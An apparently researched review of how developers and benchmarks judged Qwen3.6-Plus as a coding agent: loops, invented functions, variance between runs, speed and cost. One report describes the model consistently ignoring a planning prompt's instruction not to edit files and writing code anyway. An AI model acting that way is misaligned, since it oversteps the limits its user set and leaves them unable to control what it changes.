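- wg0 found that the model made more things up than Claude Sonnet or MiniMax M2.5, especially in tool calls. It would duplicate content in code files, notice this later and get stuck in a loop.
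- girvo ran the same tasks in the same harness with Qwen3.5-Plus and the new model. The new one did notably worse and got caught in "ridiculous thought loops".
- noelsusman used a planning prompt that told the model not to edit any files. It consistently ignored this and began to write the code.

The third complaint fits what Lv and colleagues found in OpenClaw, where some agents made a mostly correct fix but forgot an explicit instruction. girvo's experience conflicts with Alibaba's scores and with RoadmapBench, both of which show an improvement over the previous generation. But Vals AI's index in April placed the new model slightly behind Qwen3.5-Plus, so girvo's result is not implausible.

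In another Hacker News thread, about the token record, a developer described how the free version of Qwen3.6-Plus failed at a task in Claude Code. The project had an old and a new way of defining software packages, and the developer asked the model to convert one package to the new way. The model mixed up the two, tried to convert the package in the wrong direction and got stuck. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an older open model, completed the conversion without help. The developer was new to these tools and suspected that the prompt was partly to blame.

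Loops like these could also come from how the harness connects to the model, because an agent that loses its earlier reasoning after each tool call may well repeat itself. None of the posts gives enough detail to tell whether this happened.

Other developers had better results. The user nl tested the free version on 25 agentic tasks of their own, and it solved 23. Only four models had scored higher. However, the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B also solved 23, so the tasks may have been too easy to separate the two. Simon Willison, a programmer who asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle in SVG code, called Qwen3.6-Plus's drawing "pretty solid".

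The operator of a benchmark called Gert Labs reported that the model did worse than Alibaba's published scores when it had to answer in one attempt, but "dramatically better" once it had tools, though the tool tests were still running at the time. The improvement with tools fits Cookie-Bench, where the model's interactive pages ranked higher for functionality with tools than without.

Qwen3.6-Plus's results vary between attempts at the same task, which could explain why developers disagree about it so much. The developer suyoumo ran it three times on each of 151 tasks in Alibaba's command-line tool. It solved 44 tasks at least once, but only 18 in all three attempts. Lv and colleagues found a similar but smaller gap between its best and average results.

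The model isn't especially fast, though none of these developers complained that it was slow. OpenRouter measured 34 tokens per second at one point and 52 at another. Writing the 40,000 output tokens of the example session would take about 20 minutes at the lower speed and 13 at the higher, plus the time to read the input and run the tests.

A developer at Hummingbird Labs wrote large C# programs with Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, having each model review the other's code. In *I Think Qwen 3.6 Plus Has Strong Coding Capabilities* (2026), the developer preferred Qwen's code but found the model more expensive than expected, and so reserved it for reviews. DeepSeek was selling its model at a quarter of the normal price at the time. The developer also cited DeepSeek's million-token context as an advantage, although Qwen3.6-Plus has the same context length.

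The most detailed signed report comes from Fabio Akita, a developer who blogs as AkitaOnRails. Akita used the same prompt to ask each model to build a chat app with Ruby on Rails, a web framework, and RubyLLM, a library for calling language models. In a 16 April update to *Testing Open Source and Commercial LLMs* (2026), Akita placed Qwen3.6-Plus in the third tier because its code called functions that RubyLLM didn't have.

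Akita then checked the code of 24 models against the library itself instead of relying on memory. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)* (2026) reports that several models thought to have invented functions had actually written correct code. It is unclear whether Qwen3.6-Plus was one of them. That model's revised score was 71 out of 100, compared with 87 for Kimi K2.6, according to AI-Radar's *K2.6 Stands Out in Independent Coding Benchmarks* (2026). Akita gave Claude Opus 4.7 a score of 97. Cookie-Bench ranks the three models in the same order, but Akita's scores come from one app and one prompt.
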